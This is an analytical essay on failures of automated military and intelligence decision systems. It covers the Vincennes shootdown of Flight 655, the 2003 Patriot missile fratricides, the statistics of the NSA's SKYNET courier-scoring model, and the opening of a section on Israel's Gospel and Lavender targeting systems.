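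Fogarty's list of those items includes no rate of climb, so an operator apparently had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Between 16 and 12 miles from the ship, the airliner gained about 1,100 feet in a little under 40 seconds, roughly 30 feet a second. During a two-second glance, the five-digit reading would have risen by about 60. Fogarty called altitude "one of the most useful indicators" that an aircraft is not hostile, yet the large screens showed the incorrect label "F-14" and not the altitude, which was correct.

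Rogers therefore learned the aircraft's altitude from spoken reports. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, had become convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, and he called out updates at every gap on a crowded voice circuit. After the aircraft passed 15 miles, he reported that it was descending, although his own read-out showed it climbing. The air-defence officer beside Rogers passed the report on without looking at the read-out directly in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators. He was also keeping headquarters informed by radio, which Fogarty thought had left him less able to judge the track for himself.

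Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached it independently. If they had only heard him say it, Rogers was getting the same mistake from four people. Another operator announced that "the contact" was decreasing in altitude without giving its track number. Nobody who heard a spoken report like this could tell which console it came from or which aircraft it described.

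### The reused track number

A master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), offered a different explanation for the reported descent. It drew on interviews with Rogers to reconstruct what had happened to the airliner's track number.

Each ship on the data link had its own block of track numbers, so that every object would have one number across the force. The Vincennes and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, detected the airliner at almost the same time. The Vincennes numbered it 4474. The Sides dropped off the link, rejoined and reported it as 4131, a number from outside its own block. Aegis correctly identified the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators. A destroyer then gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship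 relayed this track to the Vincennes.

As the airliner neared a range of 20 miles, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen. According to Rogers, the reply was that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. Cox accepts this account and writes that the report "was true, but for the wrong aircraft".

The tapes give some support to the theory that the crew read data from the wrong track. At 10:22 one console displayed track 4474 for five seconds, showing an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, though it never exceeded 385. Stress alone does not obviously explain why their figures were so close to the one on the console. Fogarty ruled out a confusion of tracks on the data link, but his finding covers only track number 4131.

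The statistics in the thesis are much weaker. Dotterway removed the recollections that agreed with the tapes and showed that the rest fell along a line of descent, with a correlation of −0.84 between altitude and time. Selecting the data this way would favour a downward line whether or not a second aircraft was involved. The read-out for the A-6 would also have shown its range of 110 miles, which nobody seems to have noticed. A single five-second look cannot by itself explain repeated reports of descent over the following two minutes.

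Fogarty's medical experts preferred "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. His report also suggests a simpler explanation, that the coordinator called out ranges which others took for altitudes, or confused the two himself. At 12 miles the airliner was at about 12,000 feet, so its range in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were nearly the same number. The range was falling while the altitude was rising. At least one memory came from the airliner's fall into the sea. A supervisor recalled it at 7,800 feet, a height the tapes show it passed 33 seconds after the missile struck. The ship's report that day gave the same figure. Time's *Blaming men not machines* recounts that Crowe at first told the public much the same story.

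These explanations can be combined, since one reading from the wrong aircraft could have started the belief and expectation could have kept it going. But any neat reconstruction warrants caution. According to a Johns Hopkins APL notice (2009) for a talk by Reuben Pitts, who led the analysis of the Aegis data for Fogarty, much of what people have written about the incident is incorrect.

### Whether the system worked

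Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The tapes support this, as does the judgment of David Carlson, captain of the Sides, that the aircraft was no threat. Some of Carlson's crew thought it was a civilian flight, although the officer they told did not remember hearing this. Carlson did not share his assessment because, as Cox explains, he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture from its Aegis radar, which was in fact better than his.

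Crowe went further and argued that the crew's errors probably made no difference. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. This argument is plausible for the mistaken label but less so for the mistaken altitude reports. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles, against his air-defence officer's request, because the aircraft was not emitting radar signals that identified it as a fighter. General George Crist, who headed Central Command and also reviewed the report, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

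The opposing view is that the display was part of the failure. Dotterway quotes David Meister, a scientist at a Navy laboratory, who agreed that human error had played a major role but attributed it to "the people who designed the system". An expert told the Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* that the engineers had automated nearly everything except identification. The crew therefore had to make the hardest judgement themselves, with very little time.

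The official recommendations more or less amount to an admission that a system can work as designed and still be badly designed. Fogarty wanted the option of displaying altitude on the large screens and a code reader that followed the selected aircraft. After seeing a mock-up, Crowe asked for an "ascending" or "descending" indicator and a way to separate crucial data from the rest.

Later tests indicate that the trouble was not peculiar to one crew in its first battle. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace the Navy's research programme on tactical decisions under stress to the Vincennes and to the 1987 Iraqi air attack on the frigate USS Stark. The programme's researchers put experienced officers through simulated coastal missions with the existing equipment. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the equipment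 did not serve the officers well.

The display design explains why nobody corrected the coordinator and the air-defence officer, but it does not explain or excuse their own errors. The coordinator reported a descent while his read-out showed a climb, and the air-defence officer did not glance at his. An upward arrow beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screens would have shown the contradiction to every officer in the command area, including Rogers, whose own screen was set to the gunboats.

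Rogers could have learned what the report of "descending" was based on by asking for a fresh reading of the right track, but he had less than half a minute and no reason to think he needed one. Neither a complex algorithm nor secrecy kept the information from him. Trusting the machine would have saved Flight 655, but it was the wrong policy for the Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003, who trusted a false machine classification. No one can now establish exactly what Rogers had in front of him. The tapes recorded the airliner's altitude throughout its climb and even as it fell, but the investigators could extract nothing from the display system that he and his two senior officers were using.

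## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Fifteen years after the Vincennes, US Army air-defence crews in Iraq made the opposite mistake when they acted on their computers' incorrect classifications of aircraft. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

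Patriot is a mobile air-defence system built by Raytheon. Two soldiers control each battery from radar screens in a truck, and a battalion command post directs several batteries. In Iraq, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, notes that they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could still defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

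### How a battery classified and fired

The Patriot's computer classifies each object it tracks by its position, speed, flight path, electronic emissions and reply to a radio query. A ballistic missile flies very fast in a steep arc, from which the computer can calculate its launch and impact points. An anti-radiation missile is harder to distinguish because it flies down towards the radar, as an aircraft returning to a nearby base may do.

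The radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), is the same kind that the Vincennes used. Coalition aircraft in Iraq had an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is more ambiguous because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not reply either.

The Patriot has two firing modes, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, but a person must order each launch. In automatic mode, the computer fires at anything that meets its criteria unless a person stops it.

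In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard could fire at almost anything it detected, because there is little friendly traffic at that height and the alternative was a nuclear explosion. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they fail in unusual or ambiguous situations, and says the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence it.

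The Army first told Patriot crews not to use automatic engagement. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots engaged Iraqi Scud missiles, and by 2002 official guidance made it the default. One reason was the short time available to respond. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one type of short-range Iraqi missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

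### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

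The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but they were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met them as soon as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew could check very little. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board believed that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder.

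The crew could also have waited. The board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and waiting would have been frightening for people who believed a missile was heading for them.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a simpler explanation. It concluded that the transponder failure caused the misidentification and that the crew was not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it also listed the criteria, the training, the isolation of the battery and several other factors. By contrast, Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* overstates the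 role of automation when it argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss. The same automation would not have engaged the Tornado if the transponder had been working.

A person probably approved this launch. CSET says that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong classification. The British summary says the crew launched the missile. Human approval added little because the operator had hardly any evidence beyond what the computer had already used.

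### The F-16

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 flying about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Central Command's account in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that the battery had apparently prepared to fire.

It is unclear what the battery's computer classified the F-16 as, or how long anyone had to check the classification. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) states, without giving a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was at the screens to overrule the system.

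The pilot also had to act on a machine's warning. According to the Defense Science Board, the Americans in the air believed the battery was an enemy missile system. An aircraft's warning receiver can show that a radar has locked on, but not why. Pilots could check by calling the radar aircraft that controlled the airspace. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that several aircrews had made such calls, frantically, to get a Patriot battery to break its lock.

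### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The system could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and reported it, and the battalion command post accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and concluded that it was the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

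The agreement between the two batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false ballistic missile tracks. The second battery's report may have come from the same interference as the first, in which case it added little or no evidence.

The officer in charge at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The false track led the interceptor to an area with no ballistic missile, where the radar seeker it carries for the final approach found the F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

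Because of the commanders' safeguard, the order to get ready had become the order to fire, though its name had not changed. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the fullest account of what the crew could have checked. A tab on the display would have shown whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The crew had only seconds before the predicted impact, and the interceptors launched before anyone could look at it. Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the battery during the invasion but relied partly on unnamed sources for the events of that night.

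The battalion already knew about false tracks. Before the invasion, Riggs watched its soldiers in Kuwait follow what their screens showed as an incoming missile until a Raytheon employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The target was a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but the U.S. Army's internal paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) records that Patriot sites in different countries did not share information about such anomalies. It also says that soldiers knew very little about the system's initial settings or how these affected the battle.

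Investigators disagreed about blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but decided that no discipline was warranted. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command post for not aborting the missile in flight, and calls that recommendation hindsight bias. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working, so nobody could reconstruct the night as Fogarty had reconstructed the Vincennes engagement.

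### Eleven engagements and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counts nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight of them definite successes and one a probable success. Adding the two friendly aircraft that Patriots hit makes eleven engagements, so 18 percent hit friendly aircraft. Ding gives 25 percent, or three out of twelve, because he includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery did not fire.

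Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile engaged. Patriot shot down only one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, yet these shootdowns made up nearly a fifth of the engagements. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a mistake that occurred once in a million observations would probably have happened during the war.

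The same ratio shows how little the Tornado's failure to reply proved. Suppose IFF failed on one friendly aircraft in a hundred. A missile never replies, so the lack of a reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, but this raises them from 1:4,000 to only 1:40. The flight path adds some evidence, but not much if aircraft regularly descend past the battery on their way home. The board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

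The board's second finding was that the links, the means of matching tracks and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there". Military planners had tended to assume that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared their data and matched their tracks. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion, and sometimes even that was weak.

More links would probably have helped the Tornado, because somebody else on the network might have known its identity. The F/A-18 is harder for the doctrine to explain, because the batteries and the command post were in contact and that contact strengthened a shared mistake. They needed a source that was not prone to the same errors, such as an aircraft radar that was tracking White's flight home.

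The third finding was that a largely automatic system whose operators were trained to trust it suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board asked for more operator control and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the Army added satellite radios to battalion command posts and improved the software that classifies and matches tracks.

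### Why the crews trusted the system

Hawley had warned the Army in a 1992 paper that it was heading for trouble if it kept using automatic mode. By his account, the apparent success against Scuds in 1991 made the Army complacent. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. The remaining training was mostly drills that a crew could pass by following the procedure, with little practice in deciding whether the computer was right.

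Automation also changed the operator's job from identifying targets by hand to supervising a computer that was usually right. An Army general described the result to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The operator's attention drifts, and he loses track of what is happening in the air around him. When something goes wrong, he notices late and must work out the situation before he can intervene. Over months, he also loses his skill at judging targets from lack of practice.

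Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate. He wants to keep the automatic mode, which may be the only defence against a large salvo of missiles, but he wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when to trust it.

Hawley's argument draws on laboratory research and long experience, and it fits what the British board found about training. But the incidents are weak evidence that crews had lost skill. Nobody measured the crews' skills before the war, and a highly skilled crew in the Tornado case would still have had one minute, no Mode 1 codes and no direct link to headquarters. Ding similarly doubts that more experience would have reduced the risk much. He puts more of the blame on a development process in which soldiers tried the system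 only when it was too late to redesign it. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or told trainees about it. Hawley criticises the same process, so the two differ mostly in emphasis.

### Patriot and Aegis

CSET attributes much of the difference between how the Army uses Patriot and how the Navy uses Aegis to doctrine and training. The two systems have very similar modes, from manual identification to automatic fire. Army doctrine made automatic engagement the default, and Army training encouraged trust in the system. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track, even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty.

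The comparison is persuasive about how the services differed but less persuasive about the effects of that difference. It rests on a handful of accidents, and a cruiser can assign far more people to identification than a two-soldier control station can. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, so it is not evidence of how that crew had trained. Its guidance for sailors with little time and no correct IFF reply was that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", which is close to the inference that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

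The Navy's approach has not prevented the same kind of error since. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group had misidentified the jet as an anti-ship missile, and that the first signs of the mistake included a radio call of "Stop shooting at us." The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that a second jet narrowly escaped, and that an unexpectedly early attack by Houthi forces in Yemen had strained both crew and equipment.

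If Riggs's sources are right, the night White died offers a closer comparison. About 100 miles south of the battery that shot him down, the screens of another Patriot battery began showing the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers held fire while they examined the flight data, and the jet survived. These officers served in the same army and used the same kind of equipment as the crew that shot White down, but they were farther from the front and had more time.

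The next day, the screens of the battery that had killed White showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with its command post. Its officers had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. If one had been a real missile, the crew would have had no better way of knowing.

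## The NSA's SKYNET program in Pakistan

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, used its SKYNET program to search phone records from Pakistan for people who behaved like al-Qaeda couriers. The program used metadata, which shows where a phone was and which numbers it exchanged calls with, but not what anyone said. The Patriot's computer could use the greater speed and altitude of a ballistic missile to distinguish it from an aircraft, but no comparable physical difference separates a courier from a salesman who takes the same bus every week. SKYNET is an early documented case of software that scores people based on their behavior, as Israel's Lavender system later did in Gaza.

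Almost everything the public knows about SKYNET comes from two slide decks leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), dated June 2012 and subtitled "Courier Detection via Machine Learning", covers the experiment. The Intercept's other *SKYNET* deck (2015) describes the wider program and what analysts did with its results.

The idea was reasonable because al-Qaeda's leaders relied on couriers, and the CIA had found Osama bin Laden by using calling patterns to track one of them, as The Intercept (2015) noted in its report on the slides.

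### From call records to a score

The NSA obtained call records in bulk from Pakistan's main phone companies. Its analysts treated each pairing of a phone number with a SIM card as a "selector" and kept about 55 million selectors that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They avoided following calls outward from known suspects, so a person could score highly without ever having been in contact with one.

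The NSA described each phone by 80 features. One was probably the number of different cell towers it had used, because the couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis. The second slide deck lists other behaviour that interested the NSA: trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, overnight stays, receiving calls but making none, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and often switching the phone off.

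The analysts attributed seven phones to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership. They first averaged the features of these phones and scored every other phone by its distance from the average. At the threshold that flagged half the couriers, this method also flagged 20 percent of other phones, or 11 million across the country.

They then tried a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees that vote. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than thirty towers in a month and whether it made fewer than five calls. To build a tree, the algorithm looks for the question that best separates the couriers' phones from the rest, splits the phones accordingly, and repeats the process within each group. It gives every tree a different random sample of phones and lets each question draw on only a few randomly chosen features, so that the trees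 make different mistakes. A new phone then goes through all the trees, and its score is the share that vote "courier". If 300 out of 500 trees do so, the score is 0.6. (These numbers are only an illustration, since the analysts left the questions and the number of trees out of their slides.)

The analysts again chose the threshold that caught half the couriers, and they reported very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

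To test the random forest, the analysts left out one courier's phone at a time, trained on the other six and on ordinary phones, and checked how the omitted phone scored. They also drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. The forest marked 0.18 percent of these as couriers' phones. The analysts then looked for more examples by searching NSA intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracting the mobile numbers and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these numbers to the training data cut the false alarm rate to 0.008 percent.

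### False alarms among 55 million phones

The forest would wrongly mark 99,000 of the 55 million phones at the 0.18 percent rate and 4,400 at the 0.008 percent rate. If each phone has one owner, it would wrongly mark the same number of people.

The slides contain no estimate of how many couriers there were, so the table shows results for three guesses. In each case, half of the couriers are assumed to exceed the threshold.

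| Real couriers | Couriers marked | Chance that a marked phone is a courier's (false alarm rate 0.18%) | The same chance (false alarm rate 0.008%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

Even at the lower false-positive rate, Pakistan would need 8,800 couriers for half of the marked phones to belong to couriers. Yee (2024), in *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis*, calls 0.18 percent very high "considering that the base rate is also high". In fact, 0.18 percent is very high because the base rate is tiny.

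The forest was still a very effective filter, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.00008 = 6,250, compared with 18 for the road sensor in the earlier example. If there were 100 couriers, a phone picked at random would have a 1 in 550,000 chance of belonging to one, while a marked phone would have about a 1 in 90 chance. That improvement is very useful for choosing whose records to read next, but a 1 in 90 chance is far too low a basis for deciding whom to kill.

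The figure of 4,400 is also uncertain, because the 0.008 percent rate behind it amounts to only eight phones in a sample of 100,000. Sampling error alone would allow a true figure of roughly 2,000 to 8,000 phones nationwide. The 50 percent detection rate is even less certain because it comes from seven phones. A true rate of 20 or 80 percent would not be very surprising.

### The reporter at the top of the list

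The analysts highlighted the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It belonged to "PROB AHMED ZAIDAN", where "PROB" appears to mean "probably". Ahmad Zaidan was the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera. Their slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. He "absolutely" denied belonging to either.

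Zaidan's reporting on the Taliban and al-Qaeda explains why he fitted the pattern. He had interviewed bin Laden more than once, and his work meant travelling to meet people in hiding and staying in touch with them. In a sense he also carried their messages. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and Al Jazeera broadcast a number of the tapes he received. Call records could show that he behaved like a courier, but not that the messages he carried were being broadcast on television.

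His case also exposes a weakness in the error rates, because the false alarm rate of 0.008 percent is an average over a population in which most people travel less than couriers do. The rate must be far higher for people whose jobs require courier-like travel. The analysts had seen a similar problem with their averaging method. In early experiments, they could set its threshold so that false alarms and misses were both between 10 and 20 percent, but it did "much worse" once they compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and that the NSA and its closest allies were not already interested in. They reported no test against reporters, lorry drivers or aid workers.

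Zaidan was already listed in the American database of suspected terrorists, which held over a million names. If officials had listed him for his contacts with al-Qaeda, and he scored highly because of the travel those contacts required, then both the listing and the score resulted from his job. An analyst who treated them as separate pieces of evidence would be double counting, as with the relayed radar report. The slides contain no evidence for the listing, and the government declined to explain it to The Intercept.

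The NSA had a good reason to watch the journalist Ahmad Zaydan's phone, even if he had done nothing wrong. In 2010, Bin Laden warned his deputies that someone might be monitoring journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan", on their way to meetings.

The Brotherhood label is harder for outsiders to judge. Syria's transitional president appointed Zaidan as his media adviser in August 2025, and Jordan Daily reports that analysts saw this as possible outreach to the Brotherhood, or at least to one of its former figures. The appointment is not evidence either way on whether he worked for al-Qaeda.

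### How far to trust the test

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known statistical criticisms, which Popular Science quotes in *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* He objected that there were very few known cases for training and testing the model. He added that if the NSA had tested it on the same records it was trained on, the resulting measure of success was worthless.

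The analysts removed each courier's phone from the training data before scoring it, so they did not test the forest on courier phones it had already seen. It is unclear from the slides whether they measured false alarms on the same 100,000 ordinary phones that they had trained the forest to reject. If they did, the real false alarm rate was higher than the rate they measured.

Removing one phone at a time is also a valid test only if the seven phones are independent of one another. Couriers were supposed to swap SIM cards often. If two of the seven phones belonged to one man, or to two men who travelled together, the random forest could have identified the removed phone because its data resembled the other's.

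Ball's complaint about the small number of cases is the more serious one. If half of all Pakistanis have a trait unrelated to being a courier, the chance that all seven couriers have it is 1 in 128. With 80 such independent traits, the chance that all seven share at least one is 47 percent. The forest could then learn to treat a coincidence as a sign of guilt. The test would catch some of these coincidences, but not habits peculiar to one group of men working for the same leaders.

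Adding phone numbers from the intelligence reports gave the random forest more examples, but their labels were less certain. Yee argues that "terrorist" has no agreed definition, so a model trained on such labels reproduces the biases of whoever assigned them. Yee would therefore use machine learning only to recognise specific people already deemed terrorists, never to find possible terrorists in a wider group. This criticism applies less to the original seven phones, because "courier" is a narrower label than "terrorist". It applies fully to the added numbers, since a number can appear in a report about couriers without belonging to one.

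With the new examples, the mean reciprocal rank worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure averages 1/rank over the missing couriers, so a courier in first place counts as 1 and one in tenth place as 0.1. Both figures are far better than the 1/23,000 expected from random ordering. But if any of the seven had come first, the average would have been at least 1/7, so the forest apparently never ranked a missing courier first.

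As a further check, the analysts counted how many high-scoring phones the NSA had already "tasked", or chosen for surveillance. According to the results table in the ACLU's copy of the slides, 21 of the top 500 had been tasked, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. The analysts concluded that they were on the right track.

The forest was finding people who interested the NSA, but they were not necessarily couriers. The visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's intelligence service and somebody described only as "Sikh Extremist". The check may also have been partly circular. Before the analysts added the numbers from the reports, the forest had put only 5 tasked phones in the top 500. Some of the added numbers were presumably tasked already, and the slides do not show whether the analysts removed them before counting. In any case, comparing the results with the agency's existing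 suspicions cannot reveal that those suspicions are wrong.

### Leads or targets

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the program may have mislabelled thousands of Pakistanis. The arithmetic supports this only if somebody applied the threshold to the whole country and treated every marked phone as a terrorist's. The slides show no sign of either step. The analysts looked at the top of a ranked list and called their results preliminary.

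The second deck lists the courier models among many other tools. An analyst with a lead was supposed to examine the routes of the suspect's phone, find likely meeting places and list the other phones there at the same time. The analyst would also look for a "sidekick" travelling with the suspect and compare the results with known suspects. One slide calls for a "Human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports.

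Martin Robbins replied similarly in the Guardian, questioning whether and how anyone had used SKYNET to choose targets. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes the dispute and argues that the program is unlikely to have selected targets alone, and that officials more probably used such analysis as one source among several, as in Afghanistan. Yee nevertheless states as fact that the US military used SKYNET in carrying out CIA drone strikes in Pakistan, which the slides do not support.

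Zaidan sued the US government in 2017 because he believed the program had put him on a kill list. A federal judge dismissed his claim the next year, finding that he had alleged nothing that connected a high score to such a list.

There is no public evidence that anyone died because of a SKYNET score, but outsiders cannot rule out this possibility. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". He could have meant tracking a known person's phone, which is a different task from discovering a suspect. The NSA refused to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results.

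Even if the output was only a lead, the follow-up could multiply a mistake or fail to catch it. Analysts were instructed to repeat the search with every phone it turned up, so one mistaken lead could produce others. And if the forest had picked somebody for his unusual travel, a closer look at that travel would find the same pattern and could not independently confirm the lead. Just Security argues that the government puts far more resources into identifying targets than into verifying that people are civilians.

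### What an analyst could ask of the score

An analyst given only a phone number and a score of 0.6 could ask how many phones scored higher and how often a random phone scored that high in the tests. The answers would help him decide what to read first.

The score of 60 percent was the share of decision trees that classified the phone as a courier's, not the probability that it belonged to one, which might have been 1 percent. The commander also could not learn why the phone scored highly. An engineer can follow a phone through any single tree because each question is readable, but the hundreds of different paths do not add up to a reason that anyone could check against the facts.

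The random forest also could not determine what the man was doing in Lahore or whether he was the one carrying the phone. Yee quotes a whistleblower from the American drone program who said that analysts sometimes discovered months or years later that "it was his mother's phone the whole time". Even a correct answer from the model would not settle whether anyone could lawfully attack him. According to Just Security, that depends largely on what a person does, not on whom he resembles.

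An analyst with the underlying records and some knowledge of the person could answer several of these questions, but he would also have to be willing to change his mind. The slide about Zaidan listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, and the same short list included "works for Al Jazeera", the most likely explanation for his score.

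## The Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza

The Israeli military used two systems to find targets in the Gaza war. The war followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites to bomb. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Lavender resembles SKYNET, but Israeli officers have described many strikes that began with a Lavender score.

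Their testimony comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'* (November 2023) covers the Gospel and draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *'Lavender'* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who served in the war. All of them spoke anonymously. The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024) used the same six accounts, which Abraham had shared with the newspaper, so it is not independent confirmation. It attributes two well-known quotations to different officers, while +972 attributes both to a senior officer it calls B.

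| Reported figure | Who supplied it | The army's position |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new targets a day in 2021 | Aviv Kochavi, former chief of staff, in an interview | Its own claim |
| 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days | The army's spokesperson | Its own figure |
| Up to 37,000 people marked | Four of the six officers | Denies that such a kill list exists |
| About 90 percent accuracy | Officers describing an internal check of several hundred names | Denies using AI to identify militants |
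| About 20 seconds per check | B., describing his own work | Says analysts must examine each target independently |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers, one for each number | Says it assesses every strike individually |

### The supply of targets

In 2019 the army created a division of several hundred officers and soldiers to produce targets faster with AI. Kochavi said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the division's "machine" produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. The comparison makes the machine look more productive than it should, because the earlier years were quiet, May 2021 was a war, and the standard for a target may have changed.

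According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), The Gospel uses drone footage, intercepted communications and records of how people move. Its recommended targets include private houses where suspected militants live. A former officer told +972 Magazine that a person looks at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Another source, who had worked in the new division, said staff followed a checklist and felt judged by the number of targets they generated.

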